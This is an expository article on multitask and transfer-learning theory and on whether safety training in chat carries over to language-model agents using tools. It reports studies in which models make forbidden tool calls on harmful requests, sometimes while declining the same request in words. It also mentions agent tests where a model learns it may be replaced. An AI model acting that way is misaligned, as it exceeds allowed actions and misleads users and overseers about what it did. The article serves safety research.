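# When training on many related tasks makes learned safety behaviour transfer to unseen ones

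## Tasks, shared features and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, partly by giving it examples of, or rewards for, safe conduct such as refusing to help with fraud or asking before it deletes a file. This training covers only a sample of the situations in which people will later use the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) accept in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety work at the AI company Anthropic, that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might act badly and train on each one. Safe behaviour therefore has to carry over to situations the training did not cover. Machine-learning researchers call this transfer, and they have studied since the 1990s when it helps and when it does damage.

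A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests in chat, then give it tools, which are functions it can call to fetch a web page, move money or change a record. A model that acts over many steps with such tools is an agent. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that tools raise the stakes because a chat answer can do harm only through the user who reads it, while an agent can do harm directly. The model's safety training taught it to decline in words but included no examples of withholding a payment, so whether it will withhold a harmful one is a question of transfer.

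### Tasks, domains and heads

A task is a kind of input and the behaviour the developer wants in response. Refusing to write a phishing email in chat and refusing to send that email through a mail tool are different tasks, even if the same person asks for both. A domain is a subject area or setting that groups tasks, such as health, law, chat or tool use.

Training on one task can help with another only if the model uses some of the same computations for both. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes numerical features from the output of the layer before. Features used for several tasks make up a shared representation, and the part of the network that turns them into the output for one task is that task's head. In the example, a shared feature might indicate that fulfilling a request would injure someone. One head would turn it into a written refusal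 and another into a decision not to call the tool. If the model had instead learned to link certain phrasings directly to an apology, that training would not help it decide whether to call the tool.

This picture fits language models only roughly. A language model has a single output, the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and it writes both refusals and tool calls as sequences of these tokens. "Head" then has to mean whatever late computation determines whether the model refuses or calls a tool, and that computation is harder to identify than a separate output unit.

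### Caruana's shared hidden layer

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained one network on several tasks at the same time, when the usual practice was to train one network per problem. Others had tried this idea in the years before, and Caruana drew it together. Each task had its own output, and the same hidden layer (the layer between input and output) fed all the outputs. An error on any task therefore adjusts features that all the tasks use.

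One of Caruana's experiments simulated a road as a strip of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction. He added eight more outputs, including the positions of the road's edges and centre and the brightness of its surface. The networks with all nine outputs had a steering error about 16% lower than the best single-task networks and about 28% lower than the single-task average. They saw the same images as the single-task networks and differed only in having more labels to learn from.

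Extra outputs might help for reasons unrelated to what the extra tasks teach, for instance by adding noise that keeps a network from memorising its examples. To rule this out, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the images, which kept their overall distribution but broke their link to the road. The advantage disappeared, so it must have come from the information in the extra tasks. He could not say in general what makes tasks "related" enough for this. He listed the lack of a definition among the field's most important open problems and doubted that any theory would ever reliably predict which tasks help each other.

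The safety problem is harder than Caruana's in one respect, because it requires transfer to unseen tasks. His networks had training examples for every task, including steering, and were tested only on new images for those same tasks.

### Positive, negative, few-shot and zero-shot transfer

Transfer is positive when training on one task improves behaviour on another, and negative when it worsens it. Either way the claim rests on a comparison with a model that lacked the training in question. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, use a definition that makes the comparison explicit. Write $S$ for the data from the source task, $T$ for the data from the target task, $\theta$ for the training procedure and $\epsilon_T$ for the error on the target. The negative transfer gap is

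$$\text{NTG} = \epsilon_T(\theta(S,T)) - \epsilon_T(\theta(\varnothing,T)),$$

the error with the source data minus the error without it. A gap above zero means that the source data did harm.

In few-shot transfer, the training data includes a few examples from $T$, so we would also train our chat model on a handful of tool calls that it should decline. In zero-shot transfer, the training data includes no examples from $T$. (Both terms often refer to examples in a prompt, but here they refer to training examples.) Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can compute the gap when the target has no labelled data. Safety researchers get round this by writing labelled tests for the target task and keeping them out of training.

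The sign of the gap can also depend on which errors one counts. Caruana trained a network to pick out pneumonia patients at low risk of death, then added a second output that learned the same outcome under a different error measure. With the second output, the death rate fell by 10.8% among the tenth of patients the network ranked safest, but rose by 1.9% among the safest half. The rise was within the noise, but Caruana still listed the case under transfer that hurts. An agent with tools can err by making harmful calls or by failing to make useful ones, so an agent that never uses its tools scores perfectly if one counts only harmful calls.

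### Where safety enters training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training an openly published language model. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the bigger of the team's two models learned to predict the next token across 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining continued this on 100 billion tokens, which the team chose mainly to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Then came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses; preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining, midtraining and a short extension to longer texts took about 47 days in total, and the remaining stages took about nine.

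Safety training has mostly taken place in post-training, through example refusals and rewards for harmless answers. Behaviour can still change a good deal at that stage. The larger Olmo reasoning model's safety score rose from 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and to 83.6 when the team ran the reinforcement learning for longer.

Some developers now also use the slot between pretraining and fine-tuning for document training: text about how an AI behaves or should behave. Kutasov and colleagues combine all three for Claude, Anthropic's model, with documents about the company's written constitution for it, then example conversations, then reinforcement learning. (At the time of Claude 4 the safety part had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and it did not hold when the model worked as an agent.)

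Earlier training stages can determine what a model learns from a later one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical statements of preference about cheese. Beforehand, one copy was trained on documents that attributed those preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to attachment to American culture. After fine-tuning, the first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Both copies generalised beyond cheese, but a developer who wanted affordability would count only the first as a success, so a claim of transfer has to specify which behaviour was meant to transfer.

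### Four meanings of "unseen"

Papers report that a model did well on "unseen" cases, but the word covers very different distances from the training data. Suppose that a model's safety training consisted of refusing chat requests about financial fraud:

| What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|
| The examples | Another fraud request in the same style |
| The wording | The same request inside a role play, or under different standing instructions |
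| The domain | A chat request for a stranger's medical records |
| The kind of behaviour | Holding back a fraudulent payment when the model has a payment tool |

Ordinary machine-learning tests use new examples of a familiar task, which provide the least evidence about safety in use. Testing with new wording goes a step further, and wording alone can change behaviour a great deal. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models as agents, using the same tools and scenarios but three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. One version was neutral, one stressed caution and one encouraged tool use. Across the three versions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive.

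When a model is tested in a new domain, the wanted behaviour stays the same but the subject changes. To pass, the model needs a feature more general than "this is about fraud", and it must know enough about the new domain, such as medicine or law, to recognise harm in it.

When a task calls for a new kind of behaviour, recognising the harm may no longer be enough, because the safe output is different. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the running example almost directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each to five models as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus added pressure. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was forbidden, for example because it lacked a required approval. The models refused 44 to 76% of the requests in chat. With tools, even without the added pressure, each model made a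 forbidden call on between 10 and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

The low end of that range makes Command R 7B look better than it is, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is also confounded. The chat versions never mention tools and the tool versions name specific ones, so the wording changed along with the behaviour.

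Still, a model can refuse a request in words yet act on it within a single run, where the wording of the request is the same for both. In all six models they tested, Cartagena and Teixeira found cases where the model made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in its final answer, including 219 cases under the system prompt that stressed caution. Five of their seven scenarios per domain used tricks meant to get past a model's safeguards, but Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same mismatch with plain requests. Across seven smaller open models, 33.6% of the tool calls made on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

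In practice, tests of agents often differ from the training in several ways at once. Li and colleagues trained models on short conversations of one question and one answer, then tested them as company email agents that learn they may be replaced. The test involves long material and tools. The model discovers the chance to misbehave along the way, whereas a chat request would state it openly. Behaving well also has a downside for the model, which must accept its own replacement. When a model fails such a test, we can't tell from the result alone which of these differences kept the training from working.

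### Testing for transfer

The figures from Gupta and colleagues show a gap between two behaviours of finished models. The comparison does not include the same models without chat training, so it cannot show how much that training contributed to safety with tools. The gap might be what remains after a good deal of positive transfer.

Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in any example. They then gave the models a tool that fetches web pages and tested them on 296 other harmful requests. In three models, the rate of tool calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. This looks like zero-shot transfer from refusing in writing to not calling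 the tool.

The other four runs show why the test needs harmless requests. Two models stopped calling the tool on harmless requests as well, one produced garbled repetitions of tool calls, and one lost enough ordinary tool use (down to 80.7%) to make the result hard to interpret. Each model had a single training run and was compared with itself before training. The results are decent evidence that such transfer can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does.

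A stronger design leaves a whole domain out of training and adds a control with equal training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They gave two versions of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, but only one version's training included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then repeated the training with all health and science conversations removed from that share, and the model still improved on health. They also did the reverse, using only trait conversations about health and testing the model in other domains.

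The control serves the same purpose as Caruana's shuffled labels. More reinforcement learning of any kind may change how a model behaves, so separating that effect from the effect of the trait data requires a second model with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The same team used a weaker control when they tested whether the traits would survive harmful fine-tuning, comparing the trait-trained model with one that had had no reinforcement learning at all. This makes their conclusion weaker, and they acknowledge that further work must separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

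Leaving a domain out is also a weaker test of transfer for a language model than for one of Caruana's networks. Jagadeesh and colleagues removed health from the trait conversations, but pretraining text contains a lot of medicine, and OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training. Their experiment therefore tests whether a trait spreads to a subject the model already knows well, which is presumably easier than spreading to an unfamiliar one.

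The last element of the design is to test models on tasks increasingly different from the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues began with new scenarios of the kind they had trained on, then moved to benchmarks with other domains, tasks and grading methods. A single test close to the training data can be very misleading. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios built like those in their own test, in which an AI with a strong goal finds an unethical way to reach it. Misbehaviour fell on the test but not in separate automated audits that covered other situations. They also chose models pretrained before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so none of them could have read about the test beforehand.

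## How training on several tasks recovers the features they share

Caruana's steering network improved when it was also trained to predict the edges of the road, but he could not say in general which tasks would help each other. Theorists have since answered this for a simplified model in which all tasks use the same features and differ only in how each task's head combines them. Their proofs show how many tasks and examples a learner needs to recover the features, and what conditions the tasks must meet. A language model breaks several of the assumptions behind these proofs.

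The papers use different letters for the same quantities, so here $t$ is the number of training tasks, $n$ the number of examples per training task, $m$ the number of examples of the new task, $d$ the number of values in an input, and $r$ the number of shared features.

### Tasks from a common environment

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Baxter proved the first general bounds of this kind. His learner draws $t$ tasks at random from an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. It takes $n$ examples of each task and looks for features that help with all $t$ tasks. In one of his examples, handwriting recognition, each task is to tell one character, such as A, from all the others. Removing small rotations from an image helps with all of these tasks, including those for characters the learner has never seen.

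Suppose that the part of the network that computes the features has $W$ adjustable weights. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the accuracy wanted, Baxter's theorem requires about $W$ training tasks with

$$n \approx r + \frac{W}{t}$$

examples each. Features that work on the training tasks will then, with high probability, work about as well on average on new tasks from the same environment. A new task needs only about $r$ examples, because the learner has only its head left to fit.

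Each training task needs $r$ examples for its own head, and the tasks share the $W$ examples needed to learn the features. If the learner already has the features, $W$ is zero and adding tasks doesn't reduce the number of examples each one needs. Baxter also describes an experiment in which he and Bartlett trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then kept it fixed while learning 2,600 others.

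His guarantee concerns the average over tasks, and he warns that it does not rule out very bad results on some of them. If the average error is 1%, as many as 2% of tasks could still have an error of 50%, so the guarantee offers little assurance against rare but serious failures. It also covers only the environment that supplied the training tasks. If a developer draws those tasks from chat alone, the guarantee does not extend to tool use.

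### More tasks or more examples of each

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened these bounds. They split the error on a new task into a part due to imperfect features and a part due to fitting the new head. With $t$ training tasks, the part due to the features shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, however many examples each training task has. On the training tasks themselves, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nt}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per task, so more examples help there.

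The paper explains the difference with an extreme environment in which every task has one input with one label. A thousand examples of such a task are a thousand copies of the same data point, so with $t$ tasks the learner has only $t$ distinct points from which to work out what the next task will look like.

If we know only that the tasks were drawn at random, no better rate is possible in general, as Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. But most applications of transfer learning use a few training tasks with a great many examples of each, as Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) observe in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. To explain why that works, they replace the random draw with an assumption about the tasks themselves.

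### One representation, many heads

In their model, the output $y$ for an input $x$ in task $j$ follows, apart from noise,

$$y \approx f_j(h(x)), \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, t.$$

The shared representation $h$ turns the $d$ values in $x$ into $r$ features. The function $f_j$ is the head for task $j$, and task 0 is the new one. The learner knows neither $h$ nor the heads, but it has a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate representations and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate heads, which are assumed to include the true ones.

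The learner first picks the representation and the $t$ heads that together give the lowest average loss on all $nt$ training examples. It then keeps that representation fixed and picks the head that gives the lowest loss on the $m$ examples of the new task.

Let $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ be the complexity of the set of representations and the set of heads. For many models, complexity is roughly the number of adjustable parameters; the formal definition measures how well functions from the set can fit pure noise. The first step must learn one representation and $t$ heads, so the total number of examples it needs across the training tasks scales as $C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})$. The number of examples needed from the new task then scales only as $C(\mathcal{F})$. A learner that ignored the training tasks would need about $C(\mathcal{H}) + C(\mathcal{F})$ examples of the new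 task.

Let $R$ be the excess error on the new task, which is the learner's error minus the error of the true representation with the true head. Up to constants and logarithms, Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that

$$R \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}.$$

The square root containing $nt$ is the error left over from training, and the one containing $m$ is the error from fitting the new head. Within the training error, the term for the representation is $C(\mathcal{H})/(nt)$, which shrinks as examples are added from any task. The term for the heads is $C(\mathcal{F})/n$, which does not shrink as tasks are added, because each training head has only its own $n$ examples. $\nu$ measures the diversity of the training tasks, and a small $\nu$ can make the bound useless however much data there is.

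### What task diversity means

Take any candidate representation $h'$ and ask what it would cost to use it in place of the true one. Let $D_{\text{train}}(h')$ be the extra error averaged over the training tasks, when each task may choose the head that suits $h'$ best. Let $D_{\text{new}}(h')$ be the extra error on the worst of the new tasks we care about, again with the best head for $h'$. The training tasks are diverse, with constants $\nu > 0$ and $\epsilon \geq 0$, if every $h'$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

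$$D_{\text{new}}(h') \;\le\; \frac{D_{\text{train}}(h')}{\nu} + \epsilon.$$

A representation that does well on the training tasks therefore cannot do very badly on a new one. With $\nu = 1$, its error on the worst new task is no larger than its average error on the training tasks, and with $\nu = 0.1$ it may be ten times as large. The constant $\epsilon$ adds a small fixed amount of slack to the bound on $R$.

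Diversity fails when some wrong representation fits all the training tasks perfectly but does badly on a new one. This can easily happen because the learner observes only outputs, which depend on the features through the training heads. If no head uses a feature, the learner could replace it with anything without changing the training loss.

This model therefore now has a definition of the kind Caruana found missing, though it differs from the everyday sense of "diverse". Refusals on a hundred subjects add little diversity if they all depend on the same one or two features. Diversity is also relative to the new tasks, so a training set can be diverse enough for one deployment but not for another.

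### A worked example with three features

The condition becomes easy to check when everything is linear. The representation then consists of $r$ weighted sums of the input values, and each head is a list of $r$ weights, $w_j$, that says how much task $j$ uses each feature. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that $\nu$ is then at least proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j w_j^{\top}.$$

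For any unit vector $v$ in feature space, $v^{\top} M v$ is the average of $(w_j \cdot v)^2$, which measures how strongly the training heads use the direction $v$. The smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is this average for the direction they use least.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an assistant has to learn three features: whether a request would injure someone, whether it involves deception, and whether the action is impossible to undo. Its training consists of three kinds of chat request. One depends only on injury, with head $(1,0,0)$, another only on deception, with head $(0,1,0)$, and the last on a mixture of the two, with head $(0.6,0.8,0)$. Then

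$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 & 0\\ 0.48 & 1.64 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The zero belongs to the third feature. Now we want the assistant to ask before it deletes a file, which depends on whether the action can be undone and so has the head $(0,0,1)$. The theorem guarantees nothing for this task. A representation that gets injury and deception right and has meaningless values in the third place would fit the training data perfectly, and no choice of head could recover the missing feature from it.

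Collecting a million more examples of these tasks, or adding a hundred new tasks that weigh injury against deception in other proportions, would leave the smallest eigenvalue at 0. Adding one task with head $(0,0,1)$ changes the eigenvalues to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The smallest is then close to its maximum of 1/3, because the three eigenvalues add up to 1 when the heads have length one.

Any added task that depends only on whether an action can be undone would work, such as warning a user before an irreversible bank transfer, even if it isn't the task we care about. With that task added, the guarantee extends to every head of bounded size, including mixtures absent from training, such as $(0,0.6,0.8)$ for irreversible acts of deception.

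The proportion of tasks that use each feature also matters. If only one training task in a hundred uses the third feature, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.01, and the factor $1/\nu$ in the bound can be a hundred or more. This is because the learner minimises the average loss, in which a mistake on that one task has a weight of 1%. So adding a single task of a missing kind to a very large collection gives a developer only a weak guarantee, unless that task has a great deal of data.

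### How much data sharing saves

Du and colleagues worked out the linear case for squared error. Without constants and logarithms, and measured in units of the noise in the labels, their bound on the excess error of a new task is

$$\frac{rd}{c\,nt} + \frac{r}{m},$$

compared with $d/m$ for a learner that starts from scratch. The constant $c$ measures how well the training inputs cover those of the new task: the training inputs must vary in every direction in which the new ones do.

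With 1,000 input values and three shared features, the number of examples the new task needs falls from the order of 1,000 to the order of 3. To reduce the excess error to 0.1 (with $c = 1$), a learner without sharing needs 10,000 examples. With sharing, it needs only 60 if it has already trained on, say, 20 tasks with 3,000 examples each.

The theorem requires at least $2r$ training tasks, which is only six here, but each must have well over $d$ examples. A developer would therefore need thousands of examples of each training task, roughly enough to learn that task on its own, so only the new task can be learned from fewer examples. The linear theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues has a similar condition.

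Safety data may well consist of many tasks with few examples each, and the older theorems fit that case better. A linear map from 1,000 values to three features has 3,000 weights, so Baxter's formula suggests about 3,000 tasks with four examples each, before applying the factor for accuracy. Maurer and colleagues advise far more than $r^2 d$ tasks for a simple classification problem, which here means far more than 9,000. A learner can therefore manage with few tasks or with few examples of each, but none of these results covers having few of both.

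### Heads that are more than weighted sums

Real tasks may combine features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, found that this does little harm if only the new task is complicated. When the training tasks are diverse and have linear heads, the new task's head can be a neural network with several layers. Such a network starts by taking weighted sums of the features, so a representation that supports every weighted sum provides all the inputs to the deeper layers.

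Complicated training heads are a much bigger problem. Xu and Tewari studied heads with one layer of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit that replaces negative values with zero. They proved that the number of training tasks needed for diversity grows at least in proportion to $2^r$, where $r$ is the number of features, which is about 8 tasks for three features and more than a million for 20. In the extreme case, where the possible heads have nothing in common, a new task is safe only if it matches one of the training tasks.

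A flexible head can also hide faults in the representation. In one of Xu and Tewari's examples, the training tasks have adjustable linear heads, while the new task uses the features as they are. If the features are rotated, the training heads can compensate and fit the data equally well. Training can therefore produce rotated features instead of the true ones, and predictions on the new task are then wrong because it has no head to correct the rotation. Xu and Tewari conclude that simpler training tasks generalise better, and their simulations with deep networks support this.

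They also show that one task with many outputs can replace many separate tasks, which helps explain why features from a single large image-classification problem are widely useful. Next-token prediction looks similar, since a language model typically scores each of many thousands of tokens with a weighted sum of its final features. This is an analogy, because their theorem assumes that the new task shares the representation.

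### When nobody knows which tasks are informative

A developer might hope that a good algorithm could work out from the data how the tasks relate. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved that this is impossible in general, even for tasks that seem ideal for sharing. In their setting the same classifier is the best one for every task, and only the inputs come from different distributions. An example would be a single refusal rule applied to requests about health, law and finance. (They do not study hidden shared features, so their theorem does not contradict the bounds above.)

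If the labels are noisy and $n$ stays fixed, no algorithm using only the data can guarantee that its error will keep falling as tasks are added. With the noisiest labels, the guaranteed error stays at about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which a learner could get from one dataset. Someone who knew in advance which datasets were informative could do better by combining them.

A dataset with correct labels can still be uninformative, because its inputs may lie far from the cases that are hard in the target task. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with an exponent $\rho$, where $n$ examples from a single source task are about as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ examples from the target. At $\rho = 2$, it takes about 10,000 source examples to replace 100 target examples. The relation can be asymmetric. For example, training on health requests may help a lot with legal ones, while training on legal requests helps little with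 health ones. The best selection of data may therefore leave out some tasks, even though all of them follow the same rule.

The problem goes away when label noise is low, since pooling all the data is then close to optimal. With noisier labels, it is enough to know which tasks are closer to the target than others. Hanneke and Kpotufe doubt that anyone would have a precise ranking, but think experts could often supply a rough one. Safety labels are probably noisy where it matters most, because people disagree about borderline requests. A developer would therefore be better off with such a ranking than relying on the number of tasks.

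### Where language models depart from the theory

*A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning* (Chan, Pereida and Bergstra, 2023) proves a diversity bound for neural networks that learn by copying an expert's actions and output a probability for each possible action. This is fairly close to how developers train language models, because supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with tokens as the actions. In four simulated control problems, agents generally did better on a new task after training on more tasks and on more data from each. The multitask agents beat agents trained on the new task alone in the two harder problems and performed similarly to them in the two simpler ones.

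In similar work on reinforcement learning, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025) proved that learning several tasks together can beat any method that learns them separately, even when the shared representation is nonlinear and unknown at the start (*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*).

Both papers still assume that all the tasks share one representation, and Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Experiments would have to determine whether a language model's refusals in chat and its decisions not to call a tool depend on the same features.

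The assumptions about inputs are also doubtful. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the inputs of all tasks come from the same distribution, which is plainly false for short chat requests and long records of tool use. Du and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new inputs vary. This could also fail, because tool records contain material that no chat request resembles.

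The learning procedure also differs. In the theorems, the learner fits a separate head for each task and keeps the representation fixed when it learns the new task. A language model uses the same output for every task, and fine-tuning usually changes the features along with whatever acts as the head. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Safety training differs from the worked example in a more hopeful way, because it starts with a pretrained model. The learner in the example had only the features it learned from three training tasks. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a lot of text about deleted files and irreversible mistakes, so it may well have the third feature. But safety training that never uses that feature still doesn't train the model to act on it.

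Even if all the assumptions held, a developer could not check the diversity condition. We could see the zero in the third place only because we had made up the heads. Nobody knows the true heads for real tasks, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that diversity can't practically be measured before training. The developer has to guess which features future tasks will need and look for training tasks that use them.

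Lu, Huang and Du (2021) studied a simple form of reinforcement learning in *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP* and found that the new task's data must also activate every learned feature. Otherwise, the learner may need about as many examples as it would without a shared representation, even if that representation is almost perfect.

The bounds for shared features all require some examples of the new task. With $m = 0$, the term $\sqrt{C(\mathcal{F})/m}$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Even with perfect features, the learner cannot tell which head the new task requires without examples. In the setting of Hanneke and Kpotufe, learning without such examples is sometimes possible because one classifier is best for every task, so there is no new head to find.

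## Handling a new task without any examples of it

A deployed model often has no examples from which to fit a head for a new task, so it has to rely on other information. The inputs may indicate what kind of setting the model is in, a rule that held in every training domain may also hold in the new one, or someone may describe the task in words. Researchers have studied all three, although much of the theory concerns blood cells, images and simple regression.

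### Learning from unlabelled inputs

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) extends a 2011 conference paper that began with a problem in blood testing. A machine measures several properties of every cell in a patient's sample, and a pathologist then separates one type of cell from the rest. The measurements vary between patients, so a boundary that works for one patient can be wrong for the next. The laboratory has labelled samples from many past patients, but only unlabelled measurements of the new patient's cells. The pathologist draws the boundary from the distribution of these measurements.

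The classifier in this theory therefore takes two inputs, a single cell $x$ and the distribution $P$ of all unlabelled cells from the same patient. It learns how its decision boundary should depend on $P$. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the ideal classifier of this kind is as good as one designed for the new domain if $P$ determines the correct labelling rule.

Unlabelled inputs could plausibly be enough to determine the right labels for blood cells, since pathologists can classify the cells without being given labels. They are not enough for an agent that works for two companies with the same sorts of files and requests, if only one company wants the agent to ask before deleting anything. The inputs look alike at both companies, so the agent will act wrongly at one of them unless someone tells it the policy.

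Even when the condition holds, the learner needs many domains. Suppose it has $t$ training domains with $n$ labelled examples each, and that the training domains and the new one all come from the same distribution over domains. In a favourable case, and without constants, the gap between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss in a new domain is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

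More examples per domain shrink only the first term of the bound. The second term is 0.5 with four domains and 0.1 with 100, however much data each domain has. These figures show how fast the bound improves, not actual error rates. A developer with a million chat requests about health, law, finance and education has a lot of data but, by this count, only four domains.

The simplest alternative is to pool the data from all domains and fit one classifier that ignores $P$. Blanchard and colleagues' method did better than pooling on synthetic data and in three real applications. They also tried a multitask method that kept the training domains partly separate, and it always did worse than pooling on new domains. What such a method learns specifically about one training domain doesn't help on a new one.

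### Holding out domains during training

Another approach is to look for a rule that is the same in every domain, so that the model doesn't have to infer anything about the new one. One way to find such a rule is meta-learning, or training across many tasks so that the model does well on a new one.

A well-known method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It looks for starting parameters from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent on a few examples. To imitate this during training, the algorithm takes a few steps on one training task, measures the result, and adjusts the starting parameters to improve it. After training, MAML still needs a few examples of the new task.

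Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, adapted the idea to new domains with no examples at all. Suppose a developer has labelled refusal data from six domains. Each iteration of their algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Split the domains into a training group of four and a held-out group of two.
2. Compute the loss $F(\theta)$ of the current parameters $\theta$ on the training group, and take a trial step to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the step.
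3. Compute the loss $G(\theta')$ of the trial parameters on the held-out group.
4. Return to $\theta$ and make the real update, which lowers $F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta')$. The number $\beta$ sets how much the held-out group counts.

The next iteration uses a new split. After training, the developer deploys the model in new domains without changing it further.

A short derivation shows what this adds to ordinary training. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters,

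$$G(\theta + \delta) \approx G(\theta) + \nabla G(\theta)\cdot\delta.$$

The trial step is $\delta = -\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$. Substituting it gives

$$F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)) \;\approx\; F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

Training on both groups together would minimise $F + \beta G$. The new part is the dot product of the two gradients. To first order, a step taken for the training group lowers the loss on the held-out group by $\alpha\nabla F\cdot\nabla G$. With $\nabla F = (3,1)$, $\nabla G = (1,2)$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the dot product is 5 and the held-out loss falls by about 0.05. With $\nabla G = (-1,2)$, the dot product is $-1$ and the same step raises the held-out loss by about 0.01. Because the objective subtracts this product, minimising the objective favours parameters at which an update for one group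 of domains also helps the other.

For instance, a model could learn to refuse harmful health requests by linking the names of drugs to refusal. Strengthening that link lowers the loss on health but does nothing for law. Strengthening a link from "this would injure someone" to refusal lowers both, and the extra term favours it. (Methods that remove gradient conflict work differently, by altering an update when two gradients already oppose each other.)

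Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 70.0%, compared with 67.2% for a network trained on the pooled data. Most of the gain came from the trial step, since accuracy was only 67.9% when they set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the dot product and leaves the rest of the method in place.

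The gain was larger in a simulation of a controller balancing a pole for up to 200 time steps. After training on six pole lengths, the controller averaged 165 steps on three new lengths. It averaged 97 with pooled training, where results varied greatly between runs, and 134 after training on a single length. Pooling several lengths was therefore worse than training on one, although this order reversed when the cart's weight also varied.

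The derivation may not explain the whole benefit. A variant that directly rewarded the cosine similarity of the two gradients, without a trial step, reached only 68.4% on the images.

Later comparisons also make the image result less impressive. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven collections of image domains and found that ordinary training on pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art. They stress that an algorithm for unseen domains is incomplete without a way to choose among trained models, because a developer can't tune on data that doesn't exist yet. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the results may be disappointing because terms added to promote generalisation leave the model with a worse fit to the training domains, which lowers accuracy everywhere.

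Safety training faces a further difficulty because the algorithm can only simulate differences that exist among its training domains. Training on medical chat and holding out legal chat simulates a change of subject, but no split of chat data simulates the move from chat to tool use. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) lists a lack of diversity among training tasks as one of the main obstacles.

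### Meta-learning for language-model safety

No one appears to have published a test of the held-out-domain algorithm on language-model safety. In the closest work, *META-IR*, Miraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) used what they call meta-learning to defend two small open models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The model writes an analysis of the risks in a request before it answers, and a search procedure looks for better analyses. An outer loop treats each family of jailbreaks, such as role play or disguised intent, as a task and raises the average reward over all families.

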